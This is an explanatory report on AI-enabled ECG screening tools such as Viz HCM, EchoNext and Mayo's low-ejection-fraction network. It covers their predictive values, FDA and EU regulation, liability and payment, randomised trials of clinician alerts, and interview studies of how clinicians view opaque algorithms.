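In this test set, a flag was nearly always right. The network flagged 224 patients, and 199 had the disease, a PPV of 89%. But Viz.ai had deliberately packed the test set with HCM, which affected 9.1% of these patients and affects about 0.2% of the population. To find the PPV at another prevalence, let p be the share of people who have the disease:

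PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The top line is the share of all people who are sick and flagged. The bottom line adds the share who are healthy and flagged. For HCM at 1 in 500, using the exact counts from the study:

PPV = (0.6838 × 0.002) / (0.6838 × 0.002 + 0.0086 × 0.998) = 0.00137 / 0.00996 = 13.7%

This is the figure the FDA reports. In every 100,000 people, the numbers would be:

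| Share with HCM | People with HCM | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (the study) | 9,105 | 6,227 | 782 | 89% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 684 | 852 | 45% |
| 0.2% (general population) | 200 | 137 | 859 | 13.7% |

The number of correct flags falls almost fifty-fold across the three rows, while the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly everyone is healthy in all three. When 1 in 500 people have HCM, a flag raises a person's chance of having it from 0.2% to about one in seven. Getting no flag lowers that chance to about 1 in 1,600, but 63 of the 200 people with the disease get no flag.

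The 13.7% PPV depends heavily on those 25 false alarms, which is why its confidence interval runs from 10.1% to 19.9%. Many of the patients were counted as healthy because their charts didn't mention HCM, which is weak evidence, since doctors so often miss the disease. If five of the 25 had undiagnosed HCM, the PPV at a prevalence of 1 in 500 would be about 17%.

A single cardiologist decided each case, and a second checked only 60. The FDA's summary also lists the Sokolow-Lyon voltage rule among the criteria for confirming HCM, which is odd because the rule is calculated from the ECG. If ECG voltages helped decide who had the disease, the network's results would look somewhat better than they should. The cardiologists also used imaging, so the effect may have been small.

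All three test hospitals were in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem, so "geographically diverse" is a loose description of them. Sensitivity was 73.9% and 70.1% at the two Boston-area hospitals and 57.5% in Salem, where the network detected 42 of 73 cases. It also detected HCM in a smaller share of the women who had it (61.2%) than of the men (75.0%). The FDA required Viz.ai to report such differences but set no limit on how large they could be.

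### Cleveland Clinic's first eight months

Cleveland Clinic switched the software on in February 2024 for all adult ECGs at its main campus. Over the next eight and a half months, the network analyzed the first ECG of 45,873 patients without pacemakers and flagged 1,265 (2.8%). According to Cleveland Clinic, 511 of those patients had already been diagnosed with HCM, 63 were newly diagnosed because of the flag, and 691 had no evidence of the disease.

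Patients with HCM accounted for 45% of the flags, far above the 13.7% that the FDA expected in the general population. The hospital has a specialist HCM centre, so it sees many more such patients than an ordinary hospital. But the 511 patients already known to have HCM gained nothing from the alert. Among the 754 flagged patients without a previous diagnosis, 63 (8.4%) had HCM. Doctors had to assess about 12 patients for each new diagnosis, which meant around three patients a day across the campus.

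The 8.4% is the more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, since it counts only patients for whom a flag could give doctors new information. It is lower than 13.7% mainly because 1.5% of patients without HCM triggered false alarms, compared with 0.9% in Massachusetts. Many of these patients had a narrowed aortic valve or high blood pressure, both of which thicken the heart muscle, so the network seems to have detected the thickening but misclassified it as HCM.

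The study can't show how many cases the network missed. Its reported sensitivity was 100% at the lowest cut-off, a score of 0.85, but only because of the design: the researchers counted as cases only the patients whom the network had flagged at that cut-off. The sensitivities at higher cut-offs are shares of the same group:

| Cut-off | Share of the 574 flagged cases kept | Specificity | Approximate PPV |
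|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100% | 98.4% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 99.1% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 99.6% | 61% |

If 1 in 500 of the patients without a diagnosis had HCM, there would have been about 91 undiagnosed cases, and the 63 that the network found would be 69% of them. This rough estimate is close to the 68.4% in the FDA's summary, but patients at a large heart hospital are not a random sample.

Milind Desai, who led the study, consults for Viz.ai and has research agreements with the company. Philanthropic donations paid for the study. Desai and his colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.95 for people at high risk, such as relatives of patients, and a lower one for groups such as young athletes, where missing a case would be worse than doing extra scans. The lower cut-off produces more false alarms, and in a group where HCM is rare the PPV would be far below 45%.

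### Turning a flag into a probability

If the network only flags a patient, the doctor can't tell whether the chance of HCM is 10% or 80%. In *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tried to supply that probability. They ran Viz HCM on nearly 71,000 patients who had an ECG between March 2023 and January 2024. The network flagged 1,522 of them, and cardiologists reviewed each flagged patient's records and scans to decide who had HCM.

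The team used these verdicts to fit a logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid to a + b·s, where s is the network's score. The fitting chooses a and b so that, among patients with a calculated probability of 60%, about 60% have the disease. With the made-up values a = −18 and b = 20, a score of 0.88 would give a probability of 40%, and a score of 0.98 would give 83%. Patients stay in the same order, so the network gets no better at telling sick people from healthy ones. But a clinic can call in the most likely cases first and give each patient an estimated probability of having the disease.

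The team found that the calibrated probabilities were accurate but warned hospitals not to use them to drop low-scoring patients from review. A patient with a 10% chance of HCM still has fifty times the usual risk, and the fit covers only flagged patients, so it gives no information about the others. The values of a and b also depend on how common HCM is among a hospital's patients, and the researchers say that nobody has yet shown that the method works elsewhere. Viz.ai sponsored the study, and its corresponding author, Joshua Lampert, is a paid consultant for the company.

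This kind of number helps with a decision in a way that a heat map doesn't, though the network is just as opaque.

### The devices that followed

Viz HCM opened the way for related products. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, named after the regulation, lists 12 devices under seven product codes, for HCM, coronary artery disease, low ejection fraction, pulmonary hypertension, AF risk, high blood pressure and amyloidosis. Low ejection fraction has the most clearances, with five between September 2023 and September 2025. Innolitics' *QYE · Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists two from Anumana and one each from Eko Health, Tempus AI and Bunkerhill Health.

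Companies have since moved on to rarer or harder targets. In March 2026, *FDA approves Anumana’s pulmonary hypertension algorithm* (Debbarma, 2026) reported a clearance for software that looks for high pressure in the lung arteries. Tempus received clearance for its own version in August. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) reports that it is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain and no known pulmonary hypertension. Restricting it to patients with symptoms should raise its PPV.

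The FDA widened the category further when it cleared EchoNext on June 8, 2026. The 2023 definition describes software that identifies a single condition. EchoNext reports on structural heart disease as a whole and can then name up to six specific forms, yet FDA (2026) accepted Viz HCM as its predicate. The clearance summary applies the PPV formula to some of the six. For leaking valves, which 16.4% of the test patients had, the PPV was 42.2%. It would be 16.0% in a population where 5% had them.

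The chain of predicates is also getting longer. When FDA (2026) cleared Anumana's amyloidosis network in April, the predicate was the company's own updated low ejection fraction device. The amyloidosis network had a sensitivity of 78.9% and a specificity of 91.2% in a study of 25,525 patients at four health systems. If 1% of the patients a clinic tested had amyloidosis, the PPV would be about 8%. Each clearance rests on new clinical data, so errors don't accumulate along the chain, but the 2023 decision about what such software may be used for has settled that question for every later device.

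The amyloidosis clearance also lets Anumana change the network without going back to the FDA, under a predetermined change control plan. The company may release a retrained version if its sensitivity, its specificity and the lower ends of their confidence intervals all beat the previous version's. At least 20% of the validation data must be new each time. The other 80% can be reused, so a company that tests many candidates on largely the same patients may choose one that happens to suit those patients. The FDA's final guidance on such plans, from August 2025, is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

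### The classification order of September 2026

The FDA published the order adding Viz HCM's device type to federal regulations more than three years after authorising the device. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's list of announcements, shows the order under September 10. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day and took effect immediately. The order applies to devices from August 3, 2023, the date of the original decision, as Blankenship (2026) explains in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*.

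Despite that headline, the rules were not new. A Politico report circulated by BIVDA, a British trade association for diagnostics companies, describes these orders as an administrative last step, since granting the De Novo request already creates the device type. The FDA has been working through a backlog, and in June it published the same kind of order for a type of radiology software (FDA, 2026). All the ECG clearances up to September had gone through under the 2023 controls, and the order gave companies no new route and doctors no new protection.

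### Medicare's $136

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people, now pays hospitals for AI readings of ECGs in outpatient care. The 2026 national rate is about $136 per assessment, according to Hodson (2026), *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*. The figure comes from HeartSciences, which sells a platform for distributing such algorithms and so has an interest in hospitals knowing about the payment.

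Medicare pays the same whether or not the network finds anything, so the cost per diagnosis depends on how rare the disease is. If Medicare had paid $136 for each of Cleveland Clinic's 45,873 patients, it would have spent $6.2 million, or about $99,000 for each of the 63 new diagnoses, before the cost of any scans. At the prevalence and accuracy in Anumana's four-site study, the same fee comes to about $2,000 for each patient with a low ejection fraction whom the network flagged, though some of them had already been diagnosed with heart failure.

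These sums are an upper limit, because no insurer would pay for every ECG in a hospital, and one software licence may cover many readings. Still, judging by them, paying per reading seems to make more sense for common conditions, or for patients whose doctor already has some reason to suspect the disease. A network that checks for several diseases at once would also spread the cost.

Not every developer charges for readings. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Cardiology and Heart Surgery*, clinicians can use EchoNext for free through OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Someone still has to pay for the follow-up echocardiograms.

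### The European rules

In the European Union, an ECG network needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher under the regulation. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. For all three classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must review the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale.

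Europe has no close counterpart to the FDA's 510(k) pathway. A manufacturer can rely on another device's clinical data only if the two devices have equivalent technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Two networks that detect different diseases would not qualify as equivalent, even if both only prompt a scan. Like the FDA's controls, the European regulation requires evidence that the software works and instructions that describe its limits, but it doesn't require the software to explain each result.

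The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second set of requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs a notified body's review, and this covers nearly every ECG network that informs a diagnosis. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, check that the training data are suitable and representative, keep technical records, and make the system log its operation. The system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and its design must let a person oversee and overrule it. Hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the system.

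The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most ECG networks fall outside that right because their high-risk status comes from being medical devices. The list also includes emergency triage of patients, so the right might cover a network that sorts people with chest pain.

None of these high-risk duties binds the maker of an ECG network yet. The Act originally applied them to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed a wider reform of the medical device rules. Under that reform, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to devices, and the Commission would be left to bring some of them in through device law. As of December 2026, a manufacturer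 therefore answers mainly to the Medical Device Regulation.

### Liability for a wrong answer

Suppose that Viz HCM fails to flag a young man's ECG, his doctor orders no scan, and he later collapses. In a malpractice case in the United States, a court would judge the doctor by what a reasonable colleague would have done with the same patient. It would be hard to blame the software, because its label includes a warning that a missing flag doesn't rule out HCM, and the published sensitivity implies that the network misses nearly a third of cases. A doctor who decided not to investigate because there was no flag would have ignored the label.

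A patient might instead sue the company under state product liability law. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA clearance through 510(k) generally doesn't block such claims, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most of them. A company that takes the quicker 510(k) route is therefore more exposed to lawsuits.

Ignoring a flag is riskier for the doctor. The notification leaves a dated record that the hospital's own software identified possible HCM, and a jury may not care that only about one such flag in 12 led to a new diagnosis in Cleveland. This could push doctors to scan nearly everyone the network flags, which is roughly what the FDA intended, but it would also leave less room for the clinical judgement the label calls for.

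Europe's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly defines software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If a product's technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, and the company then has to rebut it.

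In Europe, a manufacturer that can't show why its network missed a case may thus find the presumption hard to rebut. The directive still judges a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, including from its label, so a single miss by a network with a published sensitivity of 68% would probably not count as a defect. The case for a defect would be much stronger if the network's sensitivity fell far below the published figure on a type of ECG machine that the label lists as compatible.

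The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own mistakes, which still fall under each country's negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but in 2025 it announced it was withdrawing the proposal.

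## The EAGLE trial and what clinicians did with its alerts

A positive result from an ECG network helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and researchers can't learn how often that happens by testing the network on stored recordings. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports EAGLE, a randomised trial in which Mayo Clinic tried to find out how often clinicians acted on results from its network that detects low ejection fraction.

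The EAGLE trial randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics or hospitals rather than individual patients. A doctor who received alerts for only some patients might have started looking harder for weak hearts in everyone, which would have hidden part of the effect. The 181 clinicians in one arm had access to the network's results, and the 177 in the other worked as usual.

From August 2019 to March 2020, the network analysed routine ECGs from 22,641 adults with no known heart failure. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry et al., 2022) reports that after a positive result in the intervention arm, the patient's primary care clinician received an email that suggested considering an echocardiogram and pointed to a report in the patient's electronic record. The report briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for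 questions. Clinicians who neither ordered the echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining received reminder emails. The network also scored ECGs in the usual-care arm, where clinicians didn't see the results, so that the researchers could compare flagged patients across the two arms.

### One more diagnosis per 200 patients

Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the alert arm and 1.6% in usual care, a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61), so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the observed one.

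The network flagged 6% of patients. Among them, 49.6% in the alert arm had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% in usual care, and 19.5% received a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 14.5%. HealthDay's *AI algorithm aids early* (2021) quotes Yao describing the rise in diagnoses as a relative increase of 43%, but that is the increase in the odds. The share of flagged patients who were diagnosed rose by about 34%.

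About half the alerts were not followed by an echocardiogram. Among flagged patients, 49.6% had one when clinicians received alerts, compared with 38.1% when they did not. This difference of 11.5 percentage points means that the alerts led to an extra scan for about one flagged patient in nine.

Those extra scans seem to have been worth doing. If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 39% of the flagged patients scanned in the alert arm had a low ejection fraction, compared with about 38% of those scanned in usual care. Doctors in the alert arm therefore ordered more scans but found disease about as often per scan, which suggests that some of the patients they didn't scan were also worth scanning. The unscanned half probably had less disease, since some clinicians had good reasons for not ordering the test, but very likely some of those patients had a low ejection fraction too.

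By subtraction, the network also missed roughly 40% of the patients newly diagnosed in the alert arm. One likely reason is that Mayo had trained it to find ejection fractions of 35% or less, while the trial counted anything up to 50%.

### Why half the alerts led to no scan

Between December 2019 and February 2020, Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, mostly in focus groups. They chose five of the teams that had most often ordered a scan after an alert and five of those that had done so least often. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which of the two groups a team came from.

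Many of the complaints were about email. Security, FDA rules and technical obstacles had kept the alerts out of the patient record, but the clinicians didn't know that. They rarely opened the report in the record after reading the email, and some couldn't remember where to find it. The reminders irritated them and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

The emails also came at the wrong time. One clinician would have ordered the echocardiogram on the spot if the patient had been in the room. Instead, the alert meant an extra half-hour phone call in an already full day. Some clinicians found these calls awkward because the patient felt well. One disliked the idea of ringing somebody unprompted to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so".

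Other alerts concerned patients who were already ill. The trial excluded people with known heart failure but not those with other heart disease. A clinician who kept getting alerts about patients with known heart disease said, "I started almost disregarding." Another clinician received an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure. It might be reasonable to delay a heart scan for a patient in cancer treatment. Clinicians also had no clear guidance on whether to repeat the scan when a patient's record already contained one.

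Several clinicians worried about cost, because a false alarm could mean a bill of several thousand dollars for a normal result. More scans could also delay patients who needed one urgently. The clinicians wanted evidence that finding low ejection fraction early improved patients' health, which EAGLE was not designed to provide.

Clinicians were also sometimes unsure who should follow up on an alert. The alert went to the primary care clinician even when an emergency department or surgical team had ordered the ECG. Some clinicians could not tell whether they had ordered the ECG. Others found that a cardiologist was already treating the patient, and had to choose between ignoring the alert and passing on something the cardiologist probably knew.

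About 690 patients, or 6 per cent of the 11,573 in the alert arm, triggered alerts. That is fewer than four per clinician in eight months, so too many alerts can't have been the main trouble. Clinicians had so few that they forgot their training between them, and some felt let down after their leaders had introduced the tool so enthusiastically.

Clinicians mentioned the network's opacity mainly as a difficulty in talking to patients. They found it hard to explain an unexpected, possibly false result that they could not trace to anything on the ECG. They understood what the network was for, and some thought it better than themselves at spotting patterns. "I woulda missed it," one said of a diagnosis. Barry and colleagues sorted the comments into seven themes, and none was distrust of a black box, although some clinicians worried that the training data might not match their own patients.

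Still, opacity may have contributed to other complaints. The clinician with the liver patient wondered whether the result was correct, and an explanation in the alert might have helped to settle that. The interviews also took place at the institution that developed the network, with people who had just used it in a trial, so clinicians elsewhere might object more strongly.

Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences between the themes raised by teams that ordered many scans and teams that ordered few. Both groups made much the same complaints, so the complaints alone don't explain which teams acted on the alerts.

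### High and low adopters

David Rushlow, who chairs family medicine for Mayo Clinic in the Midwest, and his colleagues studied 165 clinicians from the alert arm to see how they differed. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that how often they followed the network's recommendations varied widely. High adopters were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose a low ejection fraction. They tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, but adoption did not vary significantly with clinicians' age, sex, years in practice or number of patients.

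Rushlow said the doubling surprised the team. Some of it is built into the definitions, however, because following the recommendation means ordering an echocardiogram, which is required to diagnose a low ejection fraction. Each clinician also received about four alerts, so decisions about one or two patients could move a clinician from low to high adopter.

The finding about complex patients is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Clinicians who are used to complicated cases may be too confident in their own judgement. Or they may have more patients like those in the focus groups, with known heart disease or a more urgent problem, in which case ignoring the alert was often right. The trial didn't record enough about the unscanned patients to distinguish between these explanations.

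### On-screen alerts in a hospital

A later trial in Taipei replaced the email with a warning that appeared in the hospital's computer system as soon as the researchers' own network flagged an ECG. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied 13,631 hospital patients under the care of non-cardiologists. They allocated patients by record number, so one doctor could have patients in both arms, and they included only doctors who had agreed to take part.

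Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 1.5% of patients in the alert arm and 1.1% in usual care. The gain was about the same size as in EAGLE, but the doctors reached it differently:

| | EAGLE, usual care | EAGLE, alerts | Taipei, usual care | Taipei, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
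| Flagged patients newly diagnosed | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Share of their scans showing a low ejection fraction | about 38% | about 39% | 20.2% | 34.2% |

The Taipei doctors scanned fewer of the flagged patients when they saw the alerts, yet found more disease. Tsai and colleagues think the alerts made them more selective, partly because they consulted cardiologists more often (for 29.3% of flagged patients, against 23.5%). Consultation can't be the whole explanation, because among flagged patients who never saw a cardiologist, scans showed a low ejection fraction in 43 of 135 in the alert arm and 33 of 180 in usual care. It remains unclear how a yes-or-no flag helped doctors choose well among patients who all had the same flag, and chance may have played a part.

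The researchers also changed the trial after registering it. They had planned to recruit 84,000 patients and count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. They cut the sample, raised the limit to 50%, shortened the follow-up to 30 days, and updated the public registry in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. They disclose these changes and give clinical reasons for them. But the extra diagnoses were all in the milder range. Among flagged patients, scans showed an ejection fraction between 31% and 50% in 64 people in the alert arm and 33 in usual care, and one of 30% or less in 15 and 17. The alerts might have shown little benefit on the outcome first registered.

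A third trial, in six Nigerian hospitals, tested screening with a digital stethoscope and a 12-lead ECG network in pregnant women and new mothers, for whom heart muscle disease is a rare but serious danger. Doctors found a weak heart in 4.1% of the screened women and 2.0% of the others. But every screened woman also had an echocardiogram at the start, so it's unclear how many of the extra cases the scans would have found without the networks.

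Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the three trials. Alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one more for every 204 people screened. They had to adjust for EAGLE's design, because patients at the same clinic resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated people. The correction divides the sample by

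1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of patients in a group, and ICC, here 0.0017, measures how alike they are. With 45 groups of 503 patients, the divisor is 1.85, which shrinks EAGLE's 22,641 patients to an effective 12,216. But EAGLE randomised 120 teams, not 45 sites. With 189 patients per team, the divisor would be about 1.32 and the effective sample about 17,200. The correction was therefore probably too severe, and the result survived it.

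They rate the certainty of the evidence as high in the text but low in the accompanying table. The low rating is partly because clinicians in these trials knew which arm they were in. It seems more accurate, given the late changes in Taipei and the built-in scans in Nigeria.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

In EAGLE and in Taipei, the network ran automatically on ECGs that staff had already recorded, and clinicians only had to decide how to act on the result. In the British TRICORDER trial, they also had to make the recording. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 primary care practices and gave 96 of them training and a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG. Its software then gives a yes-or-no answer for an ejection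 fraction of 40% or less, AF and valve disease. Eko makes the device and had licensed Mayo's network, according to HealthDay, so the ejection fraction check is probably related to the one in EAGLE.

After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They didn't find significantly more AF or valve disease either, as Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

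The main reason is that clinicians hardly used it. In a year, 972 of them recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. These covered at most 1.8% of the 701,933 patients registered at those practices. Use was also very uneven. Pillay's figures in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* show that five practices made 34% of the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

By the twelfth month, nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% had either stopped or used it only infrequently. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports that Kelshiker told Imperial College London the device added steps to routine care and didn't connect well with the electronic record. Clinicians had to type in the results themselves. They said a connection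 to the record would encourage them to use the device more than being paid would.

Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, which he wrongly says had near-complete uptake because its alerts sat inside the record. The alerts came by email, and half of them led to no scan. EAGLE did have the advantage that the network ran without clinicians having to decide to use it, although they could still ignore its alerts.

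Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients who had been examined with the stethoscope with similar patients who had not. Diagnoses of heart failure were 2.33 times as common among the examined patients, and diagnoses of AF 3.45 times as common. This comparison is too weak to support the conclusion, drawn by several commentators, that the technology works and only its adoption failed. Clinicians chose whom to examine, as the trial's design paper of the same title explains, and they would naturally have used the device when a patient was breathless or had swollen legs. Matching patients on their records can't fully remove that difference. Heavier use would also have meant many more follow-up tests, since a blood test or scan found no heart failure in about two-thirds of the people the device flagged for it.

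### Whether patients did better

A new diagnosis is useful if it leads to treatment that helps. Tsai and colleagues cite older research in which people with weak hearts did better when they started treatment before symptoms appeared, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit from the alerts. But as *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out, neither EAGLE nor the Taipei trial was designed to show one. In Taipei, 30-day mortality was about the same in the alert arm (4.3%) and usual care (4.5%), but 30 days is too short for heart failure drugs to show much effect. EAGLE's researchers counted diagnoses within 90 days. A later economic analysis estimated that EAGLE's alerts cost $27,858 for each year of healthy life gained, but that estimate must assume a long-term benefit the trial never measured.

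Two other Taiwanese trials examined treatment. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes ARISE, in which a neural network alerted the cardiologist on duty to suspected ST-elevation heart attacks. The median time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without them. The trial covered 43,234 patients, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, but the timing comparison included only 67 treated patients in one arm and 65 in the other.

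The network's heart attack alerts were correct 89.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the Philips program in the ECG machines. Cardiologists who have learned that night-time alerts are usually correct have good reason to get up for one. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts from other hospital software, according to the same review.

The second trial concerned AF in patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. When those doctors saw the network's result, 23.3% of the flagged patients started an anticoagulant within 90 days, compared with 12.0% under usual care. The trial didn't show whether the additional prescriptions prevented strokes, or how many bleeds they caused.

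Only one trial of ECG alerts has shown fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 patients under 39 doctors at two Taiwanese hospitals. They used a network trained to predict death rather than any particular disease. It triggered an alert when a patient's score exceeded that of 95% of a reference population, which happened for about a tenth of emergency and ward patients. Doctors received a warning that the patient had a high risk of death and a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*.

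Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm died, against 4.3% in usual care, or one fewer death for about every 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, and its confidence interval (0.70 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect. Nearly all the benefit was among flagged patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, the cardiologist Topol puts this at seven fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients and compares it favourably with the best drugs in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main result.

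Nobody knows how the alerts saved lives. Flagged patients in the alert arm received more intensive care, which is a plausible explanation. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% under usual care, but that is roughly two deaths against 19, and it accounts for only about two of the seven lives Topol counted as saved. The others would have died of something else. In the usual-care arm, high scores were also associated with deaths from sepsis and cancer. Closer attention could well save someone with sepsis, but it seems less likely to prevent many cancer deaths within three months. An effect this large from an alert that names no disease needs to be confirmed at other hospitals, preferably by people with no stake in the software, since many of the trial's researchers may earn money from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

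The alert was also very opaque, with no diagnosis for doctors to confirm and no scan for them to order. They could open the ECG and the risk score from a link in the message, and the evidence suggests that they went to the bedside and treated the patient more intensively.

Ahmed and colleagues list two more randomised trials of alerts for low ejection fraction, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT. Neither had reported results by September 2026.

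## What clinicians in England and Sweden say about automated ECG reading

The clinicians in the EAGLE focus groups had worked with a neural network for months, and they complained mostly about emails, timing and cost. Most doctors, however, know only the rule-based program that prints its reading at the top of the ECG, so their views on AI are partly judgments of that program and partly guesses. Two interview studies from early 2024 recorded such views in detail.

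### Twenty-three NHS clinicians

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 clinicians from seven English hospitals and three general practices. Eight worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology, and five in anaesthesia or critical care, and the others were three GPs and two junior doctors. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and word of mouth. The median interview lasted 21 minutes. The clinicians first described how they read ECGs and what they thought of their current software. They then looked at pictures from the team's own algorithm, which colours a normal QT interval in cool shades and a prolonged one in warm shades, and talked about AI.

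Most of the clinicians did not trust the programs they had. They used words such as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned early in their careers to ignore the printed reading. One junior doctor remembered being "terrified" when a machine printed "STEMI" above a tracing on which the doctor could find no sign of one. A few used the program, but mainly to check a reading they had already made.

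The distrust has a real basis but is probably somewhat exaggerated. Clinicians in emergency departments see difficult ECGs, and they remember a false heart attack alarm more easily than many correct reports of a normal rhythm.

The same clinicians were hopeful about AI, which they seemed to see as different from the software they disliked. Most did not mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor said "I actually want to know less", because the department was already overwhelmed with information. Another clinician pointed out that the current programs are black boxes too, since doctors can't see how they reach a reading. A third thought that experienced ECG readers also rely on instinct. The few who did want explanations hoped to learn an algorithm's weaknesses, or to reassure patients that their doctors understood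 the machines.

This is the clearest evidence in either study against the idea that opacity puts clinicians off. It is also somewhat more believable because it goes against the interests of the researchers, who were developing an explainable algorithm. But it depends heavily on the condition "provided that it is accurate". A doctor can't judge a program's accuracy from one patient, and explanations appeal to people partly because they seem to offer a way to check.

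Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as a person's ability to understand every step from input to output. Someone could do without that and still want to know which part of the tracing set off an alert. The clinicians liked the coloured heat maps, and wanted to be able to switch them on and off and keep the original trace. One said that seeing a highlighted area "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". That is worrying, because some heat maps keep part of their appearance even after researchers erase what the network learned.

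### Oracles and blood tests

For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm for about half an hour each. Four worked in cardiology, three in surgery, and the others in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and emergency medicine. All read ECGs daily or nearly so, and their median experience was ten years. They all saw readings from the same rule-based program, and none had used AI-ECG.

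The Swedish clinicians spoke more favourably of their current program than the English clinicians did of theirs. Several relied on it to recognise a normal ECG and measure intervals such as the QRS duration. Others complained of false alarms, and one ignored the program.

One physician compared networks to "oracles" when they give no reasons for their output, and worried about how they would affect conversations with patients. Another wanted to know which part of the ECG a network had used, because the stakes in healthcare are high. But the same physician said complete transparency may be unnecessary, since doctors already act on laboratory tests such as troponin without it.

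The troponin comparison is good up to a point. Few doctors could describe the chemistry of the test, but they know what it measures and that other illnesses can raise the level, so they have some idea when to doubt it. A network's score for a weak heart doesn't measure any known substance. The nearest equivalent is knowing which patients tend to get wrong answers, such as people over 80, in whom Mayo's device produced false alarms. The comparison therefore supports thorough testing and clear labels. Allgårdh and colleagues similarly think a doctor needs to know how well the software performs, how uncertain its output is and who is responsible for acting on it.

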